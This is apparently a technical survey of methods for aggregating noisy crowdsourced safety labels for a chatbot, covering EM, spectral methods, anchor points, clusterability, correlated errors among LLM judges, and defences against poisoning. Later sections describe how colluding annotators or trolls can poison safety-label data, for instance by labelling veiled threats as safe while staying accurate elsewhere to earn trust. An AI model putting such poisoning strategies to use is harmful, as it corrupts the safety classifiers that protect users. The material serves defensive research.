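The right-hand side is an eigenvalue decomposition, which splits a matrix into the directions it only stretches (eigenvectors) and the amounts it stretches them (eigenvalues). For Crowd 1, *T S*⁻¹ has rows (0.08, 0.18) and (−0.08, 0.82). Its eigenvalues, 0.1 and 0.8, are group 3's false-alarm and detection rates. Its eigenvectors, scaled to sum to 1, are the two columns of group 1's matrix, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8).

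The operator has recovered the error rates without seeing a true label. But the decomposition doesn't show which column belongs to "unsafe", so the estimates could still have the labels swapped.

Triples are hard to estimate, and *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) warns that methods based on them may perform poorly when annotations are scarce. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) uses pairs instead, which requires further assumptions to rule out alternatives such as Crowd 2.

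### A spectral start, then EM

The eigenvalue method finds the right region but uses the data inefficiently, while EM is efficient but can settle on a wrong solution. Zhang and colleagues combined them in 2014:

1. Split the annotators at random into three groups, and average each group's reports on each text.
2. Count how the groups' reports coincide, in pairs and in triples, and decompose the result to get each group's average matrix and the share of texts with each true label. They use a tensor decomposition, which extends the calculation above to any number of labels.
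3. Match columns to labels. The column in which "unsafe" is the largest entry becomes the column for unsafe texts.
4. Estimate each person's matrix by comparing their reports with the average reports of a group they don't belong to. That group's matrix is now available, so this takes only a matrix inversion.
5. Run EM from these matrices for at least one round.

A simpler version for the one-coin model starts from pairwise agreements, as in the three-annotator example. If the average estimated accuracy is below chance, it reverses all the estimates.

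The guarantee depends on four conditions. Below, π_l is the share of texts with true label l, α_i is the probability that annotator i labels a given text, and P_g is the average of the matrices of group g's members, weighted by α_i.

| Condition | In symbols | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Every label and every annotator appears in the data | π*ₗ* > 0 and αᵢ > 0 | A collection with no unsafe texts |
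| Each group's average matrix is invertible | det *P*₉ ≠ 0 | 62.5% of a group flip 80% of labels and the rest are perfect |
| Within each group, the correct report is the most likely one on average | *P*₉(*l* given *l*) > *P*₉(*c* given *l*) for every wrong label *c* | Most of a group mark everything safe |
| The reports distinguish every pair of labels | *D̄* > 0 | Everyone guesses |

*D̄* measures how informative the average annotator is. For any two true labels, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the distribution of an annotator's reports under one label differs from the distribution under the other. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. *D̄* is the average over annotators of αᵢ times this divergence, for the pair of labels that is hardest to tell apart.

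None of the conditions requires any individual annotator to be honest, but the third applies to each group separately, which matters in small crowds. Suppose six perfect helpers and three trolls who flip 80% of their labels are split at random into three groups of three. In 68% of splits, at least one group has two or more trolls. In a group with two trolls, only 47% of the labels are right on average.

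The third condition is also stricter than necessary for safety labels. If 60% of annotators mark everything safe and the rest label every item correctly, both columns have their largest entry at "safe", so step 3 has to assign a column to "unsafe" at random. With two labels, an operator could instead give "unsafe" the column with the higher rate of "unsafe" reports. This works whenever the two average error rates sum to less than 1.

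### How fast the estimates improve

With enough annotators and a good enough start, Zhang and colleagues prove that a single round of EM labels every text correctly with high probability. The squared error of the column for label *l* in annotator *i*'s matrix is then at most a constant times

log(*m*) / (αᵢ π*ₗ* *n*),

where *m* is the number of annotators and *n* the number of texts. They also prove that no method can improve on 1/(αᵢ π*ₗ* *n*) by more than a constant factor, so the algorithm is optimal except for the logarithm. The proof assumes that none of the error rates is exactly zero, which the operator can ensure by randomly changing a few reports.

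The quantity αᵢ π*ₗ* *n* is the expected number of texts with true label *l* that the annotator labels. If 10% of texts are unsafe, an annotator who labels 1,000 texts sees about 900 safe ones and 100 unsafe ones. The squared error of the unsafe column is therefore nine times as large, and learning it as precisely as the safe column takes nine times as many labels. For an error rate of 20%, the standard error would be 1.3 percentage points on safe texts and 4 on unsafe ones. The lower bound means that no algorithm can avoid needing these extra labels within the model, though an operator can reduce the number needed by sending annotators more texts that are likely to be unsafe.

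If the number of annotators *m* is below 1/(4*D̄), any method mislabels a fixed fraction of the texts, however many there are.

*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* gives conditions under which the aggregated labels converge to the truth as annotators are added. If competent annotators are right 90% of the time and the others may always lie, majority voting is guaranteed to converge when more than 56% of annotators are competent. If competent annotators are right only 60% of the time, more than 83% must be competent. The best possible vote, which uses the annotators' true accuracies, requires only that the squared distances of those accuracies from one half add up to infinity. Annotators who consistently give wrong answers can therefore satisfy this condition just as competent ones can.

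The guarantees are not very informative for data sets of realistic size. The number of texts needed for a good start grows with 1/σ¹³, where σ measures how far the groups' pairwise tables are from being singular. In Crowd 1, σ is about 0.06, so 1/σ¹³ is about 10¹⁶. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the bound might be improvable. The condition for getting every label right is also demanding. With 100 annotators who are right 80% of the time and 10,000 texts, it requires roughly 40 labels per text at 95% confidence, even if the unstated constant in the bound is only 1.

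### What the experiments found

The algorithm does much better in practice than the bounds suggest. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 annotators and 1,000 two-label tasks, drawing each annotator's accuracy on each label at random between 30% and 90%. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels, averaged over ten runs.

| Chance that an annotator labels a task | Majority vote | EM started from majority vote | Spectral start, then EM |
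|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.85 | 7.65 | 7.64 |
| 50% | 7.97 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 1.57 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both versions of EM easily beat majority vote. Spectral initialization makes almost no difference to accuracy, though it does make EM converge faster. The test was fairly easy because the two labels were equally common, the average annotator was right 60% of the time, and even the sparsest setting had about 20 labels per task.

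The results on real data are similar. In the textual entailment task, annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another.

| Data | Labels per item | Majority vote | EM started from majority vote | Spectral start, then EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 39 | 24.07 | 11.11 | 10.09 |
| Textual entailment | 10 | 10.31 | 7.12 | 7.12 |
| Document quality | 4.6 | 34.86 | 30.02 | 29.80 |
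| Dog breeds | 9.1 | 19.58 | 16.66 | 16.89 |
| Web search results | 5.8 | 26.93 | 15.74 | 15.86 |

The two versions of EM differ most on the bird dataset, where the gap is about one photograph. Spectral initialization therefore matters mainly for the proof, at least when majority vote is a reasonable starting point.

Bonald and Combes built a harder case with 50 annotators and 10,000 tasks, in which each annotator labels a quarter of the tasks. Two annotators are right 95% of the time and two are wrong 95% of the time. The other 46 are right only 51% of the time, and their small combined edge over chance is the only evidence of which pair to trust. Majority vote gets 47% of tasks wrong, and ten rounds of EM from a spectral start get 40% wrong. Bonald and Combes's method, based on the three-annotator formula, gets 19% wrong, close to the 18% achievable when every annotator's accuracy is known.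 If the 46 are right 58% of the time instead, the error of EM from a spectral start falls to 12.7%, almost exactly the best possible.

This agrees with their theory, in which the number of texts needed to get the signs right grows with 1/*b*², where *b* is the total skill. A few able trolls who cancel out a few able helpers can therefore make the signs very hard to find, even when the sizes of the skills are easy to estimate.

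Their results on real data are less encouraging. They first removed annotators with fewer than ten labels, because otherwise none of the algorithms consistently matched majority vote. Even then, only two of six datasets showed a clear gain over majority vote. On textual entailment, majority vote had an error of 10%, ten rounds of spectral EM 16%, and their own method 38%. One older spectral algorithm had an error of 89%, almost certainly because it swapped the two labels, since reversing its answers would reduce the error to 11%. Zhang and colleagues got an error of 7% from spectral EM on the same task, perhaps partly because they ran it to convergence.

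### When honest annotators make the same mistakes

All of these methods treat agreement as evidence of accuracy. That inference fails if annotators share a source of error. Suppose A and B work independently and are right 80% of the time, while C and D both paste in the answers of one language model that is right 70% of the time. In skills, that is 0.6 for A and B and 0.4 for C and D. A's average product with C, and with D, is 0.24, but C and D always agree, so their product is 1. Applying the formula to A, C and D gives

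- C's skill: √(0.24 × 1 / 0.24) = 1
- A's skill: √(0.24 × 0.24 / 1) = 0.24

The method has in effect estimated how well each annotator predicts the language model, so the copiers appear to be perfect and A appears to be right only 62% of the time. More texts would make these wrong figures more precise.

A fourth annotator makes the problem detectable. Estimating A's skill from A, B and C gives 0.6, but estimating it from A, C and D gives 0.24. Under conditional independence, every trio that includes A should give the same estimate, apart from sampling error. With only three annotators and full confusion matrices, there are as many unknowns as observed rates, so the data can't be used to check the assumption.

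Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite an estimate that up to 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models in a summarisation task. They tested how well different scores detect cheaters by replacing some workers with simulated ones who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. Their data included 3,459 social media comments, each judged for toxicity by five workers, and a set of preferences between chatbot replies.

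AUC is the probability that a real worker scores higher than a cheater, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Scoring workers by their accuracy under Dawid–Skene gave an average AUC of 0.85 for toxicity and 0.68 for preferences. On the preference data, AUC fell markedly as the share of GPT-4 copiers rose towards 20%. In the worst tenth of simulated crowds for that data, it was 0.41 or lower, so cheaters tended to outscore real workers.

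The proposed remedy is for the operator to label the texts with a language model too. Two workers then get credit for agreeing only to the extent that the model's label doesn't predict their agreement. This raised the average AUC to 0.91 for toxicity and 0.85 for preferences. The remedy works best when the operator uses the same model as the cheaters, as in these tests. Some of the "real" workers may also have been cheating, so the true figures are uncertain.

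Shared errors are even more of a problem when the annotators are themselves language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers' families judge 1,000 sentence pairs for entailment, using the majority of 100 human labels as the truth. The effective number of independent votes among *k* judges is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With φ = 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of additional judges with the same correlation could be worth more than 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with about 94% if the judges had erred independently. Dawid–Skene did slightly worse than majority vote, at 70.7%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, whereas independence would predict about 0.02%.

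Human labels aren't independent either. Treating annotators as interchangeable, Kohli roughly estimates that ten human labels carry as much information as four to six independent ones. Better models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, as do models from the same developer.

Even an operator who knows every annotator's exact error rates can go wrong by assuming independence. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) construct a case in which two of three annotators usually vote together. On one text those two disagree, and multiplying the individual probabilities, as the E-step does, gives a 97% chance that the label is 1. The true chance is 4%, because that pattern of votes almost never occurs when the label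 is 1. They also prove that for some crowds in which every annotator is better than chance, a rule that assumes independence keeps a fixed error rate as annotators are added, while the best rule's error goes to zero.

Their alternative adds a term for each pair of judges. When six language models judged online comments for toxicity, it classified 79% of the comments correctly, compared with 72% for a weighted vote that assumed independence and 69% for majority vote. But six judges form only 15 pairs, while 1,000 crowd workers form almost 500,000, and most of those pairs would never label the same text. For a large crowd, an operator would have to model a few shared causes of error instead of every pair.

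### When some texts are harder than others

Differences in difficulty between texts also create shared errors, even when annotators don't copy each other. Suppose every annotator is right on the easy half of the texts and right 60% of the time on the hard half. Each annotator's overall accuracy is 80%, for a skill of 0.6, so the average product would be 0.36 if errors were independent. The actual average is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.2² = 0.52, which gives an estimated skill of 0.72, or an accuracy of 86%.

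That overestimate makes the fitted model much too confident when annotators agree. If the two labels are equally common, three annotators in this crowd who agree are wrong 5% of the time, but the model would estimate 0.4%.

Difficulty probably isn't the main cause of the language models' shared errors. Kohli grouped the sentence pairs by how much people disagreed about them, and adjusting for these groups explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the models' errors were independent. Using ten finer groups explained 14%. But the sentences that people disagree about aren't necessarily the ones that are hard for models, so difficulty could explain more of the gap.

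The most serious case is a kind of text that most honest annotators misjudge. If 70% of them read a certain veiled threat as harmless, adding annotators strengthens the consensus on "safe". The model cannot represent this shared error because it gives each annotator one error rate for all unsafe texts. It therefore converges to the crowd's shared reading rather than the operator's definition of "unsafe".

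### When each text has few labels

Suppose 1,000 annotators label 10,000 texts and each text gets three labels. Each annotator then labels about 30 texts, and two given annotators have on average only 0.06 texts in common. Bonald and Combes's bounds reflect this small overlap. The number of texts needed grows as 1/α², where α is the share of texts each annotator labels, so halving that share quadruples the number of texts needed.

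Splitting the crowd into three groups makes part of the calculation workable. About 22% of the texts have one label from each group, which gives about 2,200 usable triples for estimating the groups' average matrices. But each person's own matrix still has to be estimated from their 30 labels, about three of which are on unsafe texts.

With two labels per text, no three annotators label the same text, so full matrices are not identifiable without further assumptions. The one-coin model is still identifiable, because annotators A and B can share some texts, B and C others, and A and C still others. With one label per text, no two annotators share a text, so this argument no longer applies.

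## What can be estimated when each item has only one label?

When users label only their own messages, each text has only one label, so the operator cannot measure agreement between users. Dawid and Skene's EM algorithm starts from the share of annotators who called each text unsafe, which is always 0 or 1 when there is one annotator per text. Each user's labels therefore always match the algorithm's starting estimates. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) point out in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* that EM then rates all workers as perfect.

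A classifier's prediction can stand in for the missing second label, as in the SafetyMix filters. The classifier should be trained on other people's texts. A classifier that is right 70% of the time agrees with a perfect helper on 70% of texts. It agrees with a troll who flips 80% of labels on 38% of texts, if its errors are independent of the troll's. An operator who knows the classifier's accuracy can work back from these agreement rates to user accuracies of 100% and 20%.

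But the operator doesn't know the classifier's accuracy. As with any two annotators, the operator can estimate only the product of their skills from how often they agree, here 0.4 for the classifier and the helper and −0.24 for the classifier and the troll. These products also fit a classifier that is right 90% of the time, a helper who is right 75% of the time and a troll who is right 35% of the time. With redundant labels, a third annotator would let the operator estimate each skill separately. A second classifier is a poor substitute because two models trained on the same reports tend to make the same mistakes.

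Single labels can thus show which users are more reliable than others, but turning that ranking into error rates takes a further assumption.

### Anchor points

An anchor point is a text that is certainly safe or certainly unsafe. The reports on such a text depend only on the annotators, so the distribution of those reports is one column of the transition matrix.

When there are only two possible labels, the operator doesn't need to know in advance which texts are anchor points. In the earlier crowd, half the users are perfect helpers and half are trolls who flip 80% of labels. If a text has probability *t* of being unsafe, a random user reports it as unsafe with probability 0.4 + 0.2*t*. A classifier trained on the raw reports should therefore give predictions between 40% and 60%. The lowest prediction gives the column for safe texts, (0.6, 0.4), and the highest gives the column for unsafe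 texts, (0.4, 0.6). According to *Dual T*, this way of finding anchor points is proven only for two labels.

The estimate goes wrong if the collection has no true anchor points, meaning texts that are certain to be safe or unsafe. Suppose its clearest texts have a 5% and a 90% chance of being unsafe. The predicted chance of an "unsafe" report then runs from 41% to 58%, and correcting the crowd's 42% "unsafe" reports gives (0.42 − 0.41)/(0.58 − 0.41), or 6% unsafe texts, when the true share is 10%. *Beyond Images* (2022) warns that such certainty is hard to reach when the data's features are lower quality, as they often are outside image recognition.

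Errors in the classifier's predictions distort the result in the other direction, because the highest and lowest predictions are likely to have the largest errors. If they are 65% and 35%, the corrected share is 23%. *Dual T* is meant to rely less on exact probabilities. It builds one table from the classifier's probabilities at the anchor points and another from counts of how often each predicted label occurs with each reported label, then multiplies the two. Counts are easier to estimate than probabilities, but the method assumes that predicted and reported labels nearly always match. In a very noisy crowd, a good classifier's labels often differ from the reported ones. If its probabilities for the example crowd were exactly right, both tables would have 0.6 on the diagonal, and their product would have 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, which overstates the noise.

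### Clusterability

Another approach uses similar texts as stand-ins for repeated labels. Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, assume that each item and its two nearest neighbours have the same true label, whatever that label is. The three reports then work like three people's labels on a single text. Let π be the share of unsafe texts, *a* the rate of false alarms and *b* the rate of misses. The shares of texts, pairs and triples with only "unsafe" reports are

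- one text: (1 − π)*a* + π(1 − *b*)
- a text and one neighbour: (1 − π)*a*² + π(1 − *b*)²
- a text and both neighbours: (1 − π)*a*³ + π(1 − *b*)³

These are the same equations as for three identical annotators. As in the earlier comparison of two crowds, pairs alone allow several solutions, and triples are needed to choose between them. Zhu, Song and Liu prove that the solution is unique if the matrix is invertible and the correct report is the most likely one for every true label. With two labels, these conditions hold when both error rates are below one half. The estimate uses every text instead of only the anchor points, so its error shrinks faster as the collection grows.

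How often neighbours share a true label depends on the similarity measure. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, neighbours shared a true label for 99.99% of items when the measure came from a network trained on clean labels. The figure fell to about 88% when 20% of the network's training labels were wrong, and to about 79% when 40% were. When neighbours have different true labels, the method counts the difference as annotator error.

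A self-labelled text's nearest neighbours may come from the same user, a difficulty that the image tests don't have. In the example crowd, two labels on the same kind of text agree 52% of the time when they come from different users and 84% of the time when they come from one user. An operator who took the 84% figure as the agreement between different users would estimate that the crowd is 91% accurate, when it is 60% accurate. The neighbours should therefore come from different users.

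### Clusterability on harmlessness data

In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (2023), Zhu, Wang and colleagues applied this method to eleven sets of labels used to train harmless language models. Seven come from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments, and four from conversations with chatbots. The table gives percentages for five of the eleven sets.

| Data | Harmless texts labelled harmful | Harmful texts labelled harmless | Labels the method changed |
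|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, toxicity | 29.7 | 22.7 | 4.8 |
| BeaverTails | 15.4 | 11.1 | 7.0 |
| SafeRLHF | 12.5 | 10.7 | 4.5 |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 17.4 | 18.7 | 12.4 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 49.8 | 50.2 | 15.1 |

The toxicity estimates can't be right for the whole collection. With a false-alarm rate of 29.7%, at least that share of comments would be labelled toxic, but only 14% are. One possible reason is that neighbouring comments often differ in their true label.

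The figures for Anthropic Harmless give a nearly singular matrix, as if people had labelled at random. The original data consists of pairs of conversations, with the less harmful one marked in each pair. Zhu, Wang and colleagues split each pair and labelled the less harmful conversation harmless and the other harmful, even where both were harmful. The two conversations usually differ only in the last reply, so they are likely to be each other's nearest neighbours, with opposite labels.

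Reviewers checked 1,000 comments whose toxicity label the method had flagged as wrong and 1,000 that it hadn't flagged. They found 604 wrong labels, 415 of them among the flagged comments. Zhu, Wang and colleagues report this share as a hit rate of 69%, but it comes from samples of equal size, and the method flags fewer than 5% of all comments. If the error rates in the two samples (41.5% for flagged comments and 18.9% for unflagged ones) hold for the whole collection, the method finds only about 10% of the wrong labels. Some of the "errors" it misses may reflect a stricter or looser idea of toxicity.

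The method is more useful for choosing what people should review than for changing labels automatically. Of the 903 sampled comments that it marked for relabeling as toxic, the reviewers agreed on 342. Classifiers trained on the changed labels still did better on a test that used the reviewers' judgments, with an F1 score of 54 instead of 47 for one model and 55 instead of 41 for another. But half of that test consisted of flagged comments, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary ones. The study also didn't add any trolls.

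### Training the classifier and the matrices together

Instead of estimating the matrix first, the operator can learn it along with the classifier. *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels* lists work by Raykar and colleagues in 2010 as the earliest example. The usual objective is forward correction with a matrix that training can adjust. Write *f*(*x*) for the classifier's probabilities for text *x*, *P*ⱼ for user *j*'s matrix and *r* for the report. Training minimises the sum, over all reports, of

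cross-entropy between *P*ⱼ *f*(*x*) and *r*.

This objective doesn't have a unique solution. In the example crowd, two explanations fit the reports equally well: a perfect classifier and users who are right 60% of the time, or a classifier that is right 75% of the time and users who are right 70% of the time.

Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, choose between such solutions by adding a regulariser, a term that penalises some solutions more than others:

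λ × sum over users of trace(*P*ⱼ).

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal, which holds the probabilities of correct reports. The regulariser penalises a large trace, so it favours the explanation in which users are as inaccurate as the data allow. This attributes as much of the error as possible to the users rather than to the classifier. Of the two solutions above, the regulariser favours the true one, which has a trace of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, over the false one, which has a trace of 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4.

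The general proof starts from the fact that, in any solution that fits, the estimated matrix times the classifier's own confusion matrix equals the real matrix. Each diagonal entry of the real matrix is therefore a weighted average of the same row of the estimated matrix. If the largest entry in every row of the estimated matrix is on the diagonal, none of these averages can exceed the corresponding diagonal entry, so the real matrix has the smallest possible trace. With several users, Tanno and colleagues require this condition only for the average matrix. With two labels, the condition means that the average error rates sum to less than 1.

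Without that condition, the regulariser would favour the mirror solution, in which the classifier is always wrong and users are right 40% of the time, because its trace is only 0.8. To avoid this solution, Tanno and colleagues start training from matrices that describe perfect annotators. *Learning Confident Classifiers in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023) notes a further assumption, that the true label of every item is certain. This assumption doesn't hold for many borderline messages.

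*Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels* proves that the objective can identify the matrices and the classifier even without a regulariser, up to the order of the labels. The proof requires an approximate anchor point for each label and, for each label, a specialist annotator who almost always recognises it and almost never uses it wrongly. With only two labels, such a specialist is a nearly perfect annotator. The specialist's reports on the anchor points are nearly deterministic, which would be impossible if either the classifier or the specialist's matrix spread probability across labels. The operator doesn't have to know who the specialists are. The proof covers finite data and, unusually, doesn't require annotators to be independent of each other. A regularised version doesn't need specialists if there is enough data.

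Khetan and colleagues alternate between training a classifier and estimating each worker's confusion matrix. They train the classifier on the raw labels, treat its predictions as the truth to estimate the matrices, use the matrices to compute the probability of each possible true label, and train again with those probabilities as weights. Two rounds were enough in their experiments. On CIFAR-10, with one label per image, the result was close to that of a version that knew the true matrices. The 100 simulated workers in that experiment were either perfect or random, so it did not test workers who deliberately give wrong labels.

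Each of those workers labelled about 500 images, while a SafetyMix user labels about ten texts. Khetan and colleagues' guarantee, which assumes two equally common labels, asks for far more. For 1,000 workers and 95% confidence, it requires about 58,000 labels per worker. The bound is surely pessimistic, but with ten labels per user, an operator would again need shared group matrices. If *G*ₕ is the share of users in group *h* and *P*ₕ the group's matrix, the likelihood of one user's labels is

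sum over groups of *G*ₕ × product over the user's texts of [*P*ₕ *f*(*x*)]ᵣ,

where the subscript *r* picks out the probability of the label the user gave.

If workers are accurate enough, labelling many texts once can be a better use of a budget than labelling fewer texts repeatedly. In Khetan and colleagues' theory, this is true when workers are right at least 82.5% of the time, and in their experiments it held at lower accuracies too.

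### A test with adversaries

Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, tested a method for singly labelled data against deliberate liars. Their adversary gives the label it considers second most likely, which makes the lie plausible. The defence has three stages:

1. For each labeller, train a model that imitates how that person labels, using everyone else's items as unlabelled data.
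2. Ask every model to label every item, and combine the answers with a method for redundant labels.
3. Train the final classifier on the combined labels with a method that tolerates remaining errors.

The experiments used images of digits. In one attack, nine honest labellers supplied 1,000 labels each and a single adversary supplied up to 49,000, or 84% of the total. Three leading methods that ignored who had supplied each label failed as the adversary's share grew. Dawson and Polikar's method remained accurate because the adversary's model had one vote in ten, however many labels it was trained on. When Dawson and Polikar instead increased the number of adversaries, their method withstood more of them than the other methods did, but it eventually failed too.

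This defence, which trains a model to imitate each annotator, is harder to apply when the annotators are chatbot users. Ten labels from one user are too few to train such a model, and an attacker who opens many accounts gets many votes. An operator could train one model for each suspected group instead, but would first have to find the groups.

### Error rates that depend on the text

All the methods so far except Dawson and Polikar's assume an annotator has the same error rates on open and veiled threats. If the error rates can vary freely with the text, the reports no longer determine them. When 60% of users call a certain kind of message unsafe, the message may be unsafe with 40% of users wrong, or safe with 60% wrong. Comparing the message with others rules out one of these explanations, but only if the error rates are fixed.

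One compromise is to estimate a separate matrix for each group of similar items, as Zhu, Song and Liu do. On CIFAR-10 with 60% of labels wrong, using 300 local matrices raised accuracy from 70.7% to 77.4%. On a version with 100 classes, using five lowered accuracy from 53.0% to 49.8%, probably because each group had too little data to estimate its matrix's 10,000 entries.

*Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds* lets the matrix depend on both the item and the annotator. The method first collects items whose reports point so strongly to one label that the true label is fairly safe to infer. On these items, it trains a network to predict the whole crowd's matrix, then adjusts the network's last layer for each annotator. Finally, it links annotators whose adjusted layers are similar so that they can share data. This last step matters for trolls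 because, in the paper's theory, starting from the crowd's average helps less the further an annotator is from that average.

In simulations on CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong, this method reached 77.2% accuracy, versus 74.5% for the best alternative and 60.5% for a similar method that ignored who the annotators were. On three real datasets, it came first on two and second on the third. Items had an average of two labels in the simulations and between 2.5 and 4.2 in the real datasets, so these results don't show how well the method would work with one label per item. It also extrapolates its error rates for difficult items from the clear items it starts with. This would fail for a troll who labels open threats honestly but lies about veiled ones.

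The worst-case training of Guo and colleagues also works with one label per item. Suppose the estimated matrices imply that a text is unsafe with probability 70%, and the operator allows for an error of 10 percentage points. If the classifier gives the text a 90% chance of being unsafe, training computes the loss as if the true probability were 60%, the value between 60% and 80% that makes the loss largest. This raises the loss from 0.76 to 0.98, which discourages overconfidence. The method offers no protection when the estimate is off by much more than the operator allowed for, as it would be for texts that nearly all users mislabel.

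### When users choose their own texts

The guarantees for single labels assume that who labels which item is random. Khetan and colleagues assign workers to items at random, *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels* assumes that the annotator-item pairs are a random sample, and Dawson and Polikar draw every labeller's items from the same distribution. All three assumptions fail when users write their own texts.

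A user who submits only unsafe texts reveals nothing about the column of their matrix for safe texts. If a gaslight troll submits ten veiled threats and marks them all safe, an operator who already knows the texts are unsafe can see that the troll marks unsafe texts as safe. To any other operator, the record looks like that of a helper who submitted ten harmless messages. The classifier can tell the two apart only if other people have labelled similar texts correctly. If trolls supply all the texts of a certain kind, the reports fit equally well whether the texts are safe and the users honest or the texts are unsafe and the users lying, and more data from the same users won't show which is true.

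Self-selection also makes the crowd's average matrix vary with the kind of text, even if each group's matrix is fixed. Suppose the trolls in the example crowd supply half of all labels but 80% of those on veiled messages. The crowd's labels on veiled messages are then right only 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36% of the time. A correction based on the overall figure of 60% would treat the more common label as the right one and get most of these messages wrong. Using a separate matrix for each group avoids this mistake if the operator can tell which users are trolls.

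Anchor points don't solve the problem, because the clearest unsafe texts are open threats and slurs, which attackers have little reason to mislabel. If attackers label these honestly, the noise matrix estimated from them shows no labelling errors, and the correction leaves every false label on veiled messages in place. Clusterability also fails on veiled threats, because their nearest neighbours are other veiled threats with the same false label, so the labels agree and appear accurate.

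An operator can recover some of the missing information by asking users to label a few randomly assigned texts that other people wrote. Every user then labels both safe and unsafe texts, and some texts get labels from more than one user. The requests have to look like ordinary use of the chatbot, since a troll who recognises them can answer them honestly and keep lying about everything else.

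## What if the attackers collude and follow no error model?

Most of the methods described so far assume fixed error rates and independent mistakes. But attackers can agree on their answers in advance, choose which texts to mislabel, or label honestly until the operator trusts them. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning* describes adversaries who answer some tasks reliably to keep a good record and give wrong answers on the tasks they target. A transition matrix fitted to such an annotator's labels gives their average error rate, which is too high for the texts they label honestly and far too low for the ones they target.

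### How a bloc earns trust

Suppose eleven annotators label every text in a large collection, and 10% of the texts are unsafe. Eight annotators are honest, work independently and are right 80% of the time. The other three have agreed to always label one kind of veiled threat as safe and to label everything else correctly. These threats make up 2% of the collection.

| Pair of annotators | Share of texts on which they agree |
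|---|---|
| Two honest annotators | 68% |
| An honest annotator and a colluder | 79% |
| Two colluders | 100% |

On average, a colluder agrees with the other ten people 83% of the time, compared with 71% for an honest annotator. Any method that gives more weight to annotators who agree with others will therefore give the colluders the most weight.

Majority vote calls 20% of the targeted texts safe, compared with 3% if only the honest annotators voted. EM calls every targeted text safe, including those that all eight honest annotators called unsafe. Each time EM relabels a targeted text as safe, its estimate of the colluders' miss rate falls, so it gives their votes more weight on the remaining targeted texts. Starting from vote shares, it converges within about ten rounds to perfect matrices for the colluders.

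The colluders can be detected because they make their mistakes on the same texts. Measuring accuracy better would not expose them, because they are right on 98% of texts and would also beat the honest annotators on a random sample of trusted labels.

### Penalties for disagreement

Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, extend their 2014 work on computing a reputation for each annotator. They assume that most annotators are honest and follow some error model, while the rest may do anything. Using the method doesn't require knowing the error model.

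Only texts with conflicting labels affect an annotator's reputation. In the "soft" version, the people who called such a text safe split one penalty point equally, and so do the people who called it unsafe. If eight people say "unsafe" and two say "safe", each of the eight gets a penalty of 1/8 and each of the two gets 1/2. The operator removes the annotators with the highest average penalties.

A few colluders who label many texts can make this penalty higher for honest annotators than for themselves. Suppose 300 honest annotators, who make no mistakes, label ten texts each, so that each of 1,000 texts has three correct labels. Five colluders then label all 1,000 texts incorrectly. They are less than 2% of the crowd, but they outnumber the honest annotators on every text. Each honest annotator gets an average penalty of 1/3 and each colluder only 1/5, so the operator would remove honest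 annotators first. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that majority vote, and EM initialized with it, get every label wrong in such a case.

The "hard" version gives each side's whole point to one person on that side, choosing people to spread the points as evenly as possible over the crowd. A person's penalty is now the total of their points instead of an average. In the example, the 300 people on the honest side share 1,000 points, or three or four each, while the five colluders share 1,000 points, or 200 each. To label a text, the method compares the two people who received its points and uses the label from the one with the lower total.

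For this rule, Jagabathula and colleagues prove a limit on the damage that holds even if the attackers see all the honest labels before answering. In the example, five attackers could corrupt at most 40 of the 1,000 texts, provided the honest points can be spread evenly. But the limit depends on most honest annotators never making a mistake. If 20% of them make mistakes, it rises to 280 texts or more, and if all of them err occasionally, it offers no protection.

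They also prove that some damage is unavoidable. A group of attackers can label the same texts as an equally large group of honest annotators and reverse every answer. Without outside information, no method can tell the two groups apart. When every text has the same number of honest labels, the unavoidable damage is proportional to the number of attackers and inversely proportional to the number of honest labels per text.

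The soft version has a guarantee against annotators who give every text the same label, provided two conditions hold. First, the honest share of the crowd multiplied by honest annotators' average accuracy must exceed one half. The second condition compares honest annotators with the label the attackers always give. If 90% of texts are safe and the attackers mark everything safe, honest annotators must be right more than 90% of the time, because otherwise they disagree with the majority more often than the attackers do.

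Jagabathula and colleagues tested the method on five real datasets by removing up to ten workers before combining the labels. The hard version raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points for majority vote and 2.7 for EM. On one set of relevance judgements, removing six workers raised EM's accuracy from 70% to 81%. These gains are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best number of workers to remove, which an operator couldn't identify without the true labels. In simulations with about 30 adversaries among 100 workers, between 70% and 94% of the ten workers removed were adversaries or relatively inaccurate honest workers. Neither experiment tested deliberate collusion, and the simulated adversaries answered at random or always gave the same label.

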